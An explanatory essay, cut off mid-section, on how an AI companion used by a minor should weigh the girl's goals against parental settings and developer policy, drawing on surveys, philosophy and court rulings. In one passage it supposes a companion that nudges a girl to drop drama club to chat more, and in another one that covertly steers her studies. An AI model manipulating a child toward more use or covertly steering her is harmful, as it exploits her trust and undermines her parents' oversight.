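# Parents, guardians and minors as competing principals of a child's AI companion

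## The parties who direct a child's AI companion

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that a person returns to for company, advice or support. Some companies sell products for this purpose, such as Character.AI and Replika, but many people use general chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude in the same way, and the term covers both. When the user is a minor (a person under 18), at least three parties have some say in what the companion does. The minor types the messages. A guardian, the parent or other adult with legal responsibility for the minor, may set limits on the account. The developer, the company that builds or operates the companion, decides what it will do for anyone and which limits a guardian can set. These parties often want the same thing, but their wishes can conflict when a girl asks for something her father has switched off, or tells the companion something her mother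 would want to know.

### How many minors use one

Five recent US surveys bear on the question, but they differ in how they treat companions. Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that rates media and technology for families, told teens in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) that companions include Character.AI and Replika and could include ChatGPT or Claude "as companions", but not homework helpers or voice assistants that just answer questions. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, instead asked what teens had ever used chatbots for. Common Sense Media (2026) then ran a census of AI use among children as young as 9, whose definition of AI named chatbots, search summaries and image generators but not companions. The group's next survey, reported in Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*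 (2026), counted chatbots and companions together. The fifth survey, by the Jed Foundation, a mental health group, covered turning to chatbots when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed, as Chatterjee (2026) reported for NPR in *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support*.

| Survey | When | Sample | Use counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | Published July 2025 | 1,060 teens | AI companion, ever | 72% |
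| | | | AI companion, a few times a month or more | 52% |
| McClain and colleagues | Sept–Oct 2025 | 1,458 aged 13–17 | Any chatbot | 64% |
| | | | Casual conversation, ever | 16% |
| | | | Emotional support or advice, ever | 12% |
| Common Sense Media | March 2026 | 1,204 aged 9–17 | Any chatbot, ever | 67% |
| | | | Discussing feelings or personal problems, ever | 37% of AI users |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | April–May 2026 | 1,211 aged 9–17 | Chatbot or companion in free time, ever | 65% |
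| Chatterjee, on the Jed survey | Reported October 2026 | Over 5,000 tweens and teens | Chatbot when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed | About 58% |

The two 2025 results are hard to reconcile, because 72% of teens reported having used a companion by July, but only 64% reported using any chatbot that autumn. Differences in sampling may account for a few points. A more likely explanation is that many teens counted any casual conversation with ChatGPT as companion use, while fewer said yes to "emotional support or advice" because it sounds more serious. The 72% is therefore a poor measure of how many teens confide in a chatbot, and Pew's 12% may be too low.

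Most of these figures also count people who have tried an AI companion only once, but a companion is something a person returns to. The March 2026 census allows a rough estimate of regular use. Among children who used AI, 13% discussed their feelings or personal problems with it at least weekly. Since 86% of the sample used AI, this is about 11% of all 9- to 17-year-olds. Among AI users, 29% of those aged 9 to 12 had ever had such a discussion, compared with 48% of those aged 16 and 17. When asked whom they would go to first about their feelings, 56% of children chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot, though 16% of the less happy children chose a chatbot.

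Most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, yet the Youth AI Safety Institute found that 36% of 9-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion. Portfolio's *Már a 11 évesek több mint fele kipróbálta az AI-t* (2026), a Hungarian report on the same survey, put daily use outside schoolwork at 10% for ages 9 to 12 and 16% for teens. It also noted that the results do not show whether the children used their own accounts or whether a parent was helping.

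SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026) explains that the firm invited children to the March survey through parents who already belonged to its panel, and Pew's contractor recruited teens the same way. The data therefore leave out children whose parents did not want them to answer questions about their private lives, and these may be the children to whom a companion matters most.

### What a principal can do

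A principal is a party whose instructions or interests an AI system is meant to act on. The word comes from the law of agency, in which an agent acts on a principal's behalf, and in the simple case one person does everything a principal can do. Someone who hires an estate agent sets the lowest acceptable price, tells the agent to accept an offer, hears how the viewings went and keeps the proceeds. With a child's companion, different people do these things, so it helps to separate four of them:

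- To instruct the companion is to tell it, in the conversation, what to do now.
- To configure it is to fix beforehand what it may or must do, through a setting or a rule.
- To be informed by it is to receive word of what went on in the conversation.
- To be served by it is to have one's interests count as reasons for what it does.

The minor gives nearly all the instructions, and she is the person the companion is most clearly meant to serve. A guardian with a linked account can configure some of its behaviour and may receive certain alerts, but seldom instructs it directly. The guardian may gain some peace of mind, but a mother who limits late-night use normally does so for her daughter's sake, and her claim to be obeyed rests on that.

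The developer configures far more of the companion's behavior than any parent can, through training and written policies. It also decides how the other parties' instructions rank against its own; OpenAI calls its published ordering the chain of command. The developer has its own interests too, including earning revenue and limiting its exposure to lawsuits. In *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, the press release for Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, founder James Steyer said that teens were confiding in companies that "don't have kids' best interests at heart". Steyer is a campaigner, but even if one doesn't share his view, a company that profits from use has a reason to keep a child talking when she should be asleep.

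Parents and teens also disagree about who is responsible for a teen's safety with chatbots. The Family Online Safety Institute's *More Than Half of Teen AI Chatbot Users Use Them Daily* (2026) reports a survey of 1,003 teen chatbot users and 1,002 parents of such teens. In it, 88% of parents said parents were responsible, compared with 68% of teens. Among teens, 72% said they were responsible for their own safety, but only 53% of parents agreed. Fewer people in either group named the companies (43% of parents and 32% of teens). People who expect to be blamed tend to expect to make the decisions too, although responsibility for safety is not the same as authority to decide.

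### Why the guardian is an unusual principal

The guardian is usually absent from the conversation and often does not know that it is happening. In a survey by McClain and colleagues, 64% of teens reported using chatbots, while 51% of their parents said that their teen used them and 28% were not sure. Parents' and teens' answers matched in FOSI's survey, where 51% of each group reported that the teen used chatbots daily. But that survey covered only parents of chatbot users, so it is unlikely to have included parents who did not know that their teen used one.

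Guardians are absent from the conversation, so they give instructions through settings, which are a crude way to do it. A father who turns on quiet hours from ten o'clock cannot attach his reasons or the exceptions he would allow, and the companion has no easy way to ask him about them. A user can explain a puzzling request in the next message, but the father's setting stays as he left it, perhaps a year ago, when his daughter was 14 and had no exams.

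A setting also applies only to the account or device it belongs to. In the March 2026 census, 44% of the children who used AI did so on a school computer or tablet. Common Sense Media notes that people can use ChatGPT without signing up, so a child may be able to get around a limit on her account by signing out.

A parental account shows the companion that someone has certain permissions, but it is weak evidence of that person's legal relationship to the child. The person using it may be a mother with custody, a father without custody, an older brother, or the child herself with a second email address.

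Lastly, a guardian claims authority over the user as well as the tool. An employer who stops an office AI assistant from discussing football restricts only the software, and employees can still discuss football at home. A parent who sets quiet hours on her daughter's companion wants her daughter to sleep. If the girl switches to another chatbot at 11 p.m., the setting has worked as designed but hasn't achieved what the parent wanted. Unlike the employer's instruction, the parent's therefore raises the question of whether she is entitled to decide this part of her daughter's life, and until what age.

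### Stated goals and welfare

A minor's stated goal is what she says she wants. Her welfare is how well her life goes, now and later, whether or not she wants what serves it. Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas, gave an example in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), an NPR article published by KJZZ. He was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK and whether his grade average would survive. A companion that reassured him every time would have met his stated goal, but the repeated reassurance may or may not have been good for him.

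Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, suspects that it might not. According to Chatterjee, she theorizes that chatbots help with passing problems in the moment but wear down a young person's ability to handle ordinary stress. Her group's research has found loneliness rising over time among middle-school pupils who treat chatbots as company. The findings are preliminary, and Kayla Anderson, who led the Jed research, says that its data cannot show whether chatbots make students feel worse or whether unhappy students seek them out. The evidence that companions harm welfare is therefore suggestive at best, but it is enough to show that a companion cannot infer a minor's welfare from her requests.

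The companion also can't infer a girl's welfare from her guardian's settings. A father may be certain that his daughter is better off never reading about contraception, and he may be mistaken. The girl often knows things about her own life that no adult does, and much of what a 15-year-old asks for is harmless or plainly good for her. Father and daughter each have an opinion about her welfare, based on different knowledge and subject to different blind spots, and the developer has a third opinion that it wrote for millions of children at once.

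### Four cases

The following cases all involve the same 15-year-old girl, who uses a general chatbot as a companion on most days. One parent has an account linked to hers. The companion has very little information beyond what she has typed and the settings.

In Case 1, a girl's parent has set quiet hours that block the companion from ten at night. At twenty to eleven, the evening before a chemistry exam, she wants to go over the problems she keeps getting wrong and wants reassurance that she will manage. Her stated goal conflicts directly with her parent's setting. Both sleep and passing the exam matter to her welfare. The parent might well have agreed to half an hour, or might have set the limit with nights like this in mind. Whatever happens, the harm is small and mostly reversible.

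In case 2 she asks how different kinds of contraception work. Later that week she writes that she thinks she may be attracted to girls, and asks the companion to keep all of it from her parents. Such questions are common. In the March 2026 census, 60% of AI users aged 13 to 15 had asked AI about their health or body. The dispute here is over who should be told. She wants accurate answers, and she wants the companion not to pass on what she has said. Her parents may feel entitled to know, and they may be the people best placed to help her, but they may also punish her for asking. In the FOSI survey, 84% of teen users said they would be okay with a parent checking their chat history, but a teen can accept that in general and still dread it for one particular conversation.

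In Case 3, a girl talking to her companion about a friend mentions that she has been harming herself, and adds that her mother must not find out. Her stated goal is secrecy, but her welfare may require help from an adult who can be with her in person, and the linked parent is the obvious one. If the developer alerts that parent, she may get care within the hour, or she may conclude that she can't trust the companion and tell nobody the next time. If nobody alerts the parent, the companion can only try to persuade her to seek help. Chatbots do not always refer children to support. Common Sense Media found that, among children who had discussed their feelings with AI, 39% recalled a chatbot telling them where to find mental health support. The companion also has to judge how serious the danger is from a few typed lines.

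In case 4 the child says that the parent linked to her account hits her. The guardian's claim to configure the companion, and to hear from it, rests on the assumption that the guardian is looking after her. If what she says is true, that assumption is false for the person who controls the companion, and an alert to the linked account would tell the parent that she has talked. If it is untrue, or less serious than it sounds, a companion that stops treating the parent as a guardian shuts out a worried mother or father because of one message. The companion cannot check her account by visiting the house or speaking to a neighbour. It may not know whether there is another adult she trusts, and the only family contact on file may be the parent she has accused.

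## How much authority a minor's own goals carry

In the first three cases, the girl asks for half an hour of chemistry, straight answers about contraception, and secrecy from her mother. A companion could treat each request only as evidence of what is good for her. On that view, her goals stop mattering once somebody has better information about her welfare. The rival view is that some of her goals count because they are hers, even when acting on them does her no particular good.

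The argument for the rival view has three premises:

1. The minor is the person the companion serves.
2. Some of her goals are settled, and she understands what they involve.
3. To frustrate a goal of that kind wrongs her, and a larger benefit elsewhere does not simply cancel the wrong.

If all three hold, a companion needs a special justification, such as preventing serious harm, to work against such a goal, and a modest gain in the minor's welfare is not enough.

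The first premise is the easiest to accept, but it establishes very little. A vet serves the dog, and a trustee serves a baby who has inherited a house, yet neither takes orders from the one they serve. A baby's interests count before she has any plans. The premise rules out a companion that treats the girl only as a source of revenue for the developer, but the second premise is needed to show that her goals count as well as her interests.

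### Whether a minor has a settled will

The philosopher Tamar Schapiro (1999), in *What is a child?*, started from the idea that treating someone like a child is wrong on its face unless the person is one. In her sense, this means roughly acting as if someone's life is not quite hers to lead and her choices are not quite hers to make. Schapiro asked what about children could justify treating them this way.

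Schapiro's answer, which follows Kant, concerns the structure of the will. An adult has conflicting desires, but she also has a settled standpoint from which she decides which of them to act on. That standpoint makes her decisions her own in a way that her cravings are not. A young child has conflicting desires but doesn't yet have this standpoint. Schapiro compares her to a people with no government, where many voices make demands and none has the authority to speak for the whole. Because the child has to act before she develops the standpoint, adults decide for her, and they have a duty to help her work her way out of this condition. Children do part of the work through play, by trying on selves until they can speak in their own voice.

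If Schapiro is right, a companion can defer too much to a child's stated goals. A 10-year-old who announces that she is going to be a vet and will never marry may only be trying out an identity. A companion that brought up the announcement every day for a year would be treating it as a settled commitment.

PLATO's *What is a child*, a discussion from a group that promotes philosophy in schools, questions Schapiro's definition of an adult because it does not fit ordinary judgements about who is a child. Plenty of 40-year-olds lack the unified standpoint that the definition requires, and some 14-year-olds seem to have one. If lacking it justifies overruling people, it justifies overruling many adults. Another objection is that if childhood were a predicament to escape from, a pill that turned a six-year-old into an adult overnight would be a blessing, but most people would think the child had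 lost something.

The objection about adults matters more for a companion, because it suggests that age doesn't neatly separate settled wills from unsettled ones. Schapiro's account also doesn't require people to gain authority over their lives all at once. A girl of 15 may have a settled view about her friends or her faith but no real view about borrowing money. The second premise is therefore true of some goals of some minors, and Schapiro's account helps explain why it is false of most goals of small children.

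### Goals that close off the future

Suppose the girl wants to spend the spring learning Welsh, but the companion estimates that extra Spanish would do more for her grades. If it pretended that its Welsh was poor, most people would say it had wronged her, even if her grades rose. Part of that wrong is the lie, though, so a better test is a companion that openly refuses to help with Welsh until she has done her Spanish. Parents often do this to 9-year-olds, and few people think the children are wronged. A parent who does it to a 16-year-old starts to look overbearing, and software has less standing to do it than a parent. The third premise seems to hold only to the degree that the second one does.

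If the companion declines to help, she can still find a Welsh course somewhere else. Lying to her or quietly steering her away is worse, because she won't know that she needs to look elsewhere.

Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, gave a reason to override some goals even when a child holds them firmly. In a 1980 essay, he separated rights that adults and children share, such as the right not to be assaulted, from rights that only an autonomous adult can use, such as the free exercise of religion. Children have the adult rights as what *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) calls "autonomy rights in escrow", which others hold for them until they are old enough to use them. For example, someone who cuts off a baby's legs violates her right to walk later, even though she cannot walk yet. Feinberg called these rights together the right to an open future. Whoever holds them for a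 child has to protect them from her parents and, in part, from the child herself.

In Case 2, this right supports the girl, since an unplanned pregnancy at 15 would narrow her future far more than anything she could read about contraception. It would count against helping her leave school for good or post something she could never take back, even if her wish was settled.

Millum argues in *No right to an open future* that no compelling argument supports a distinctive right of this kind, and that whatever is justified in it rests on the child's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights. One difficulty for such a right is deciding when a future is open enough. Ten hours of violin a week rules out serious football, and whether that leaves enough open depends entirely on other moral judgements about which options matter. Millum's objection is persuasive, but it changes little for a companion.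 Whether we call it a right or an interest, a minor stands to lose more from a choice she can't undo, so the third premise needs an exception for such choices.

### Evolving capacities and the Gillick test

Two articles of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child bear on how much authority a minor's goals carry. According to *Observational research with adolescents*, Article 5 requires respect for parents' responsibilities, rights and duties in a manner consistent with the child's "evolving capacities", and Article 12 requires that the child's views receive "due weight" according to age and maturity. Together they express the principle that guidance should give way to self-direction as a child matures. Philosophers call the weight described in Article 12 consultative, meaning that adults must listen to the child before they decide, whereas authoritative weight would let the child's own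 decision settle the matter. The Convention binds governments rather than companies, and neither article sets an age, so a developer who relies on them still has to work out how much weight a particular child's view is due.

In England, the House of Lords went further for one kind of decision in *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and another* (1985). In December 1980 the health department had issued guidance under which a doctor could, in exceptional cases, prescribe contraception to a girl under 16 without her parents' consent. Victoria Gillick, who then had four daughters under 16, wrote to her local health authority forbidding its staff to give any of them contraceptive or abortion advice or treatment without her consent. The authority replied that treatment was a matter for the doctor's judgement, and in 1982 she sued. Nobody suggested that any of her daughters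 was likely to seek contraception without her knowledge. The dispute was over whether a parent has an absolute veto. Gillick lost in the High Court, won in the Court of Appeal and lost in the House of Lords, by three judges to two according to Oxford University Press.

Two of the majority judges gave tests that differ in a way that matters here. Lord Scarman held that the parent's right to decide on treatment ends when the child has enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what the doctor proposes. For contraception he set a high bar. The girl must understand the medical advice, but also the moral and family questions, the emotional impact of pregnancy and its termination, and the health risks of sex at her age. Lord Fraser said that a doctor may go ahead without the parents' knowledge if satisfied on five points:

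- The girl will understand the advice.
- The doctor cannot persuade her to tell her parents, or to let the doctor tell them.
- She is very likely to have sex with or without contraception.
- Without advice or treatment, her physical or mental health is likely to suffer.
- Her best interests require the doctor to act without parental consent.

Only the first of Lord Fraser's points concerns her competence, and the last lets the doctor judge her welfare. Under his test, the doctor can still refuse a girl who understands everything if the doctor thinks secrecy is bad for her. Lord Scarman came closer to giving her authority of her own, although he too expected the doctor to press her to involve her parents first.

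For both judges, competence depended on the decision. Lord Fraser thought it verged on the absurd to suggest that a 15-year-old girl could not consent to having a broken arm set, yet the same girl might not understand enough to consent to contraception. The MDU, which defends doctors in legal disputes, still tells them in its guidance *Gillick competence* to assess each child individually for the decision at hand. The principle has also spread beyond contraception. A health minister told the UK Parliament that, in the government's view, *Gillick* set a general principle for consent to treatment, though only the courts could rule on its exact scope (Hansard, 2002). But even a competent minor's decision is not always final. In 1992 the Court of Appeal overrode a 16-year-old's refusal of treatment for anorexia.

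The girl in Case 2 asks only for an explanation, and following one takes less maturity than consenting to treatment.

A companion would still find the *Gillick* test hard to apply. The Court of Appeal had wanted a fixed age of 16, and one of its judges, Lord Justice Parker, thought deciding child by child was unworkable. Lord Scarman admitted that his test would bring uncertainty, but accepted this because doctors belong to a trained and regulated profession that can punish those who abuse their discretion. Parker's objection looks overstated for a doctor, who can question the child in person, but it has more force for a companion, which has only the child's text and answers to no professional body.

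### What studies of adolescents found

*The Competency of Children and Adolescents to Make Informed Treatment Decisions* (Weithorn and Campbell, 1982) gave 96 people aged 9, 14, 18 and 21 hypothetical choices about medical treatment and scored their answers against four legal standards of competence. The 14-year-olds did as well as the adults. The 9-year-olds were worse at understanding the treatments and reasoning about them, but they expressed preferences as reasonable as those of the older groups.

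That study included nobody between 9 and 14, so it could not show at what age the change comes. *Medical decision-making in children and adolescents* (Grootens-Wiegers, Hein and colleagues, 2017) describes later research that used an interview designed for adults to test whether patients aged 6 to 18 were competent to consent to clinical research. Children aged 11.2 and over were generally competent and those aged 9.6 and under generally were not, with the crossover at about 10.4. *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children* uses findings of this kind to argue that researchers should seek children's own consent from the age of 12.

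The case for trusting 12- or 14-year-olds is weaker than these numbers make it look. According to *Competency in Child Psychiatric Inpatients* (1998), Weithorn and Campbell themselves noted that little research had tested such claims in real treatment, and Woolard, Reppucci and Redding (1996) called the empirical foundation "fragile". Answering questions about a hypothetical illness also doesn't frighten a child the way being ill can.

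In 2005 US Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia accused the American Psychological Association of inconsistency. It had stressed adolescents' immaturity in a case about the death penalty for juveniles, but in an earlier case its experts had argued that teenagers were mature enough to decide on an abortion without involving their parents. Laurence Steinberg and colleagues replied in 2009 that both claims could be true. Using data on more than 900 people aged 10 to 30, they found that the basic capacity for logical reasoning matures by 16, while psychosocial maturity, which includes impulse control and resistance to pressure from friends, takes longer. Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019) similarly concluded that juveniles may be able to deliberate well by 16, but that even young adults may decide immaturely when feelings run high. They recommended one legal age for decisions that rest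 mainly on reasoning and a later one for those that depend heavily on self-control.

Both studies compared people of different ages rather than following the same people as they grew up, and an average doesn't reliably describe any one 15-year-old. Grootens-Wiegers and colleagues illustrate this with the story of Elsa, who was diagnosed with diabetes at 4. By 10 she could adjust her own insulin pump with only light supervision. At 12 she started secondary school, where her friends did not know about her illness, and she stopped measuring her blood sugar and often took the pump off. She was friendly and remorseful with her paediatrician and promised to improve. At 14 she presumably still understood what she had understood at 10, but she was in intensive care, and at 16 she was there again after heavy drinking.

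### Late-night conversations

None of this research involved chatbots, so applying it to them takes some inference. A question about contraception on a Saturday afternoon resembles the calm tasks, which most 15-year-olds do well. If a girl writes at one in the morning, just after a break-up, that she wants to send her ex-boyfriend everything she has ever thought about him, she is not in that calm state, even if her sentences are clear. Typing may slow her down a little, and no friends are there to egg her on, but a companion that agrees with each message could do so itself.

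The goal is still hers even though she is distressed. The gap between reasoning and self-control supports delay when waiting does little harm. The companion can help her write the message and suggest that she read it again after breakfast. If she still wants to send it then, the goal is probably settled. Delay would be bad for a girl who needs emergency contraception, which works only within days of sex. It would also be dishonest for the companion to say "tomorrow" to avoid ever helping.

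Case 1 is mostly a matter of self-control, since the girl understands that she needs both sleep and chemistry. It would help to know what she would have chosen at five in the afternoon. If she would have chosen to stop at ten, her calmer goal agrees with her parent's setting, and enforcing the setting does not frustrate any settled wish. If she would have asked for an exception on the night before an exam, she and her parent really do disagree.

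### Judging competence from text

A doctor applying *Gillick* at least knows roughly how old the patient is. An AI companion may have only the developer's estimate of a user's age or a birth date the user typed in, and a child below the minimum age has a reason to type a false one.

Grootens-Wiegers and colleagues list four abilities that competence requires, and some are easier to judge from text than others. The companion can easily see whether the girl has expressed a choice. It can check her understanding by asking her to explain the matter in her own words, though she may just repeat what it told her two messages earlier. It can test her reasoning by asking what might go wrong. The fourth ability, appreciating what the facts mean for her own situation, is by far the hardest to judge. A girl can describe the pill accurately without mentioning that her boyfriend is 25, and the companion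 may not think to ask. If she has to answer a long series of questions before she gets an answer, she will look for it somewhere less careful, so the companion should question her more when she has more to lose.

A companion that a girl has talked to every day for a year may have helped form the wish it is now asked to serve. This problem hardly arises for the doctor, whose patient arrives with her wish already formed. Influence alone can't disqualify a goal, since parents, teachers, friends and novels shape nearly everything anyone wants. The goal's authority depends on how the influence worked. A girl who wants to study marine biology because her companion taught her about whales has reasons she could give a stranger. Her reasons are much weaker if she drops drama club because the companion seemed so pleased whenever she stayed home to chat, and the developer profits from that decision.

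Feinberg's advice was to choose among a child's possible futures by going along with her natural tendencies and strengthening them, but this offers only limited help here because it assumes she had those tendencies before anyone strengthened them. A better test of the drama decision would be whether she still wanted to drop the club after two weeks without the companion, and after someone had explained to her how she came to want it. The companion can seldom run that test, and it would be judging its own influence. It would be safer for the companion to give little weight to any goal that amounts to using the companion more, and none when that goal is the only argument against a parent's quiet hours. The loneliness behind such a goal is still real, and the companion shouldn't discount it.

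### The same request at 9 and at 16

Suppose a 9-year-old and a 16-year-old each tell a companion that they have decided to stop eating meat, and ask it to plan their meals for the week.

The 9-year-old's wish to be a vegetarian may be reasonable, as Weithorn and Campbell's results suggest, and she may feel strongly about it. But she probably has only a vague idea of what iron does, and she may soon change her mind. Her parents also buy and cook her food. The companion can take her seriously by telling her what vegetarians eat and helping her raise the idea with her parents at supper. Her view has consultative weight, and the meal plan can wait until an adult is involved.

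The 16-year-old can probably reason about nutrition roughly as well as an adult, and she can start eating meat again if she changes her mind, so the companion has little reason to withhold the plan. It might mention that whoever cooks would like to know, but requiring her to get permission first would treat her choice as not quite hers, which is how Schapiro describes treating someone like a child.

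Yet the older girl may be in more danger. Eating disorders often begin in adolescence, and giving up meat can be a socially acceptable way to eat less. Suppose she writes at midnight, after someone has remarked on her weight, and asks for the version with the fewest calories. She could understand the advice fully and still be in a bad state to use it. Her age gives her more authority than the 9-year-old has over an ordinary change of diet, but it isn't evidence that this change is ordinary.

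Often the companion will not know which girl is typing. Some replies suit both, such as accurate facts about protein and a question about why she wants to stop. Where the right replies differ, the companion has to weigh which mistake would be worse. Treating the 16-year-old as a child gives her an irritating and less useful answer, but if the companion treats the 9-year-old as a teenager, she may spend weeks leaving half her dinner without anyone knowing why. That favours some caution with the meal plan. The contraception question in Case 2 favours giving a plain explanation, because a 9-year-old who reads one comes to little harm, while a 15-year-old who is refused one may end up pregnant.

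## What a guardian may decide, and why

A companion that holds back a 9-year-old's meal plan until her parents are involved treats what she eats as their decision. Few people would dispute their authority here, but philosophers disagree about where it comes from, and the answer affects how far it extends. Suppose a father tells his 15-year-old daughter's companion to stop at ten at night, not to discuss contraception, and to speak up for the family's religion whenever the subject comes up.

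### Three grounds for a guardian's authority

One possible ground for the father's authority is his own freedom. In *Parents' Rights, Children's Religion*, the political philosopher Adam Swift reports that some philosophers treat raising a child as an exercise of the parent's religious liberty, and others compare it to an artist shaping marble. On either view, the father doesn't have to show that his instructions are good for his daughter. Swift objects that this makes her a means to his ends. A man's religious freedom covers his own prayers, but his daughter is a separate person who cannot leave, and nobody thinks that freedom lets him raise his neighbour's child in his faith. The objection is even stronger when he instructs her AI companion, because he can tell her himself what he believes.

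The father might instead hold his authority in trust for his daughter. Philosophers call this the fiduciary model, because a fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, must act for another person's benefit. *Special Agents*, a paper on the model, explains that fiduciaries get discretion to do their job without much outside interference, and lose it if they stop doing the job. Quiet hours therefore bind the companion even if the father has misjudged tonight, because a fiduciary may make ordinary mistakes. An instruction that serves only him, such as to find out whether his daughter prefers her mother's house, has no authority. He must be able to defend the ban on contraception as good for her, which would be hard if she is likely to have sex anyway. The religious instruction is harder to judge, because a father who believes that faith will save his daughter's soul thinks he is serving her interests.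 The model can't settle this without an account of what her interests are.

It also leaves open why a parent should hold the trust when someone else might do better. Swift imagines robots that raise children as well as parents do, or a little better, and a proposal to ban parenting. He thinks people could reasonably reject the ban, because raising children adds so much to adults' lives. If so, judging a girl's interests slightly better than her father does would not give a companion his authority.

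*Family Values*, a 2014 book by Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, derives parents' authority from the value of the family relationship. Children learn self-control and sympathy from adults whom they love and who have authority over them. These adults must act with some spontaneity and on their own judgement. A parent who chose supper and bedtime stories from an official manual would not give the child what she needs. Adults also benefit from the relationship, in ways no other kind can provide. Brighouse and Swift conclude that being a parent gives people only the rights that this relationship requires. In one of their examples, cited in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book, a father may read to his son at night, even though this gives the boy an advantage over other children, but he has no parental right to leave him a fortune, because the relationship doesn't require it.

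Judged this way, quiet hours are plainly within the father's authority, since families could hardly function if parents had to justify every bedtime. He may also say grace at dinner and let his beliefs show, which is bound to influence his daughter. *What Justifies the Family*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, quotes Brighouse and Swift as accepting that "value-shaping is an inherent part" of the relationship. But Swift argues that parents overstep when they deliberately try to influence a child's religious views. Any instruction to a companion is deliberate, and hearing her father's creed from software brings the girl no closer to him. Swift does consider moral teaching, such as honesty and respect for others, part of a parent's job, so a mother could ask the companion to object to cruel jokes.

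The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found an ambiguity in the test. Brighouse and Swift sometimes ask whether an activity is necessary to the relationship, and sometimes whether it is important enough, which would mean weighing it against other things. The difference matters for the ban on contraception, because a mother and daughter can be close without it, but the mother may feel that explaining sex to her daughter herself is one of the more important things she does.

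In *Advantage, Authority, Autonomy and Continuity*, a reply to other critics, Brighouse and Swift (2015) stressed that their claims about parents' rights were modest. Many parents would disagree. Swift himself thinks society gets those rights badly wrong, and he concedes that people who deny the importance of a child's autonomy will reject his whole approach. The theory explains better than its rivals why parents need less justification for setting a bedtime than for giving religious instruction, but a company that enforced all of it would overrule a great many families.

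### What US courts presume about parents

American courts give parents more room. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Troxel v. Granville* (2000) arose from a dispute over how often two girls should see their grandparents. Their father had died, and their mother, Tommie Granville, wanted to limit the grandparents to one short visit a month. The grandparents asked for two weekends a month and two weeks each summer. A Washington judge ordered one weekend a month, a week in the summer and four hours on each grandparent's birthday, and remarked that he had enjoyed spending weeks with his own grandparents.

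Granville won. The lead opinion, which spoke for four of the nine justices, relied on a presumption that fit parents, meaning those who care for their children adequately, act in their children's best interests. A court reviewing such a parent's decision must give it "special weight" and may not replace it just because a judge can think of a better one. The four justices did not decide how far parents' rights extend, or whether a court must find a risk of harm before it orders visits against a parent's wishes. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, accepted the presumption but pointed out that even a fit parent can treat a child "like a mere possession", and that the child has interests of her own in any such dispute.

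The justices took the presumption from a case with more at stake, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Parham v. J. R.* (1979), which concerned children whose parents had them admitted to state mental hospitals in Georgia. The court reasoned that parents have the maturity and experience that children lack, and that natural affection generally leads them to act well. Neglect and abuse can rebut the presumption, but the court did not consider them a reason to drop it for all parents. However, because a wrong decision could harm a child so seriously, parents could not have "absolute and unreviewable discretion". An independent professional had to look into the child's background, interview the child and be free to refuse admission. The child's need to remain in the hospital also had to be reviewed later.

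In March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court relied on both cases in *Mirabelli v. Bonta*, which concerned California policies that stopped public schools from telling parents about a child's gender transition at school unless the child consented. The majority thought the parents who objected would probably win because parents have a right not to be "shut out" of decisions about their children's mental health. The order it let take effect also requires schools to follow those parents' directions on names and pronouns. The ruling is preliminary, and the state can still shield children from unfit parents. Justice Elena Kagan objected that the court had rushed a case that raised difficult questions. Keaveney (2026) argues in a law review note, *Supreme Court Holds Schools Likely Required to Inform Parents*, that the decision leaves the law more uncertain.

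These rulings limit governments, so they don't give a parent a constitutional claim against a private developer. Some of the reasoning still applies, because a developer, like the Washington judge, is an outsider with general ideas about what is good for children. The companion in Case 1 would repeat the judge's mistake if it overrode the quiet hours because it estimated that half an hour of chemistry would do the girl more good than half an hour of sleep. *Parham* adds that when a parent's decision could do lasting damage, someone independent should look at the child's situation first.

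### From the child to her companion

A parent may forbid a companion altogether, but that doesn't entitle them to set whatever condition they like on its use. A father may decide not to hire a babysitter, which leaves his son without one. He may not hire one on condition that she tell the boy his mother doesn't love him, because that would hurt the boy.

Parents can use their power over a companion in at least three ways. They can restrict its hours, topics or features. They can decide what it tells the child. They can also use the child's conversations with it to learn about her or to change her mind. Parents already have these powers, to varying degrees, over other things and people in a child's life.

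| | Restrict | Direct | Observe or persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diary | A parent can take it away | There is nothing to direct | A parent can read it, but a teenager will probably feel betrayed |
| Babysitter | The parent sets the hours and the bedtime | The parent's instructions cover most of the evening | The child expects the babysitter to report back |
| Tutor | The parent chooses the subject and the hours | The parent can ask for more algebra, but not for false algebra | The parent hears about progress and little else |
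| Therapist | The parent can often start or end treatment | The therapist relies on professional judgement | The therapist tells the parent some things and keeps others private |

A companion can resemble all four within a week. The girl in Case 1 wants a tutor. In Case 2 she uses the companion partly as a diary, and in Case 3 she tells it what she might tell a therapist. She doesn't say when she switches, and her parent has one set of controls for all three uses. A parent who asks to see every session because of homework will also see things that a therapist probably wouldn't share.

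In *Parham*, the U.S. Supreme Court let psychiatrists check parents' decisions because psychiatrists' training made them hard to deceive about a family. An AI companion lacks that training, so it has a weaker claim than a therapist to overrule a parent on its own judgement. But the parent still isn't entitled to decide what it says, just as a parent who hires an unqualified tutor isn't entitled to have him teach false algebra.

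### Restricting, directing and observing

When the stakes are similar, restricting a companion needs the least justification and observing or persuading the child through it needs the most.

When a father restricts his daughter's companion, she can see that something is gone. She can argue with him about it, wait until morning or ask somebody else. Limits on hours are the easiest restrictions to justify, and turning off a feature such as voice chat is usually just as easy. Blocking a topic is more serious because she may need to know about it. If he blocks questions about contraception, for example, the companion should at least tell her that a setting on her account blocks them.

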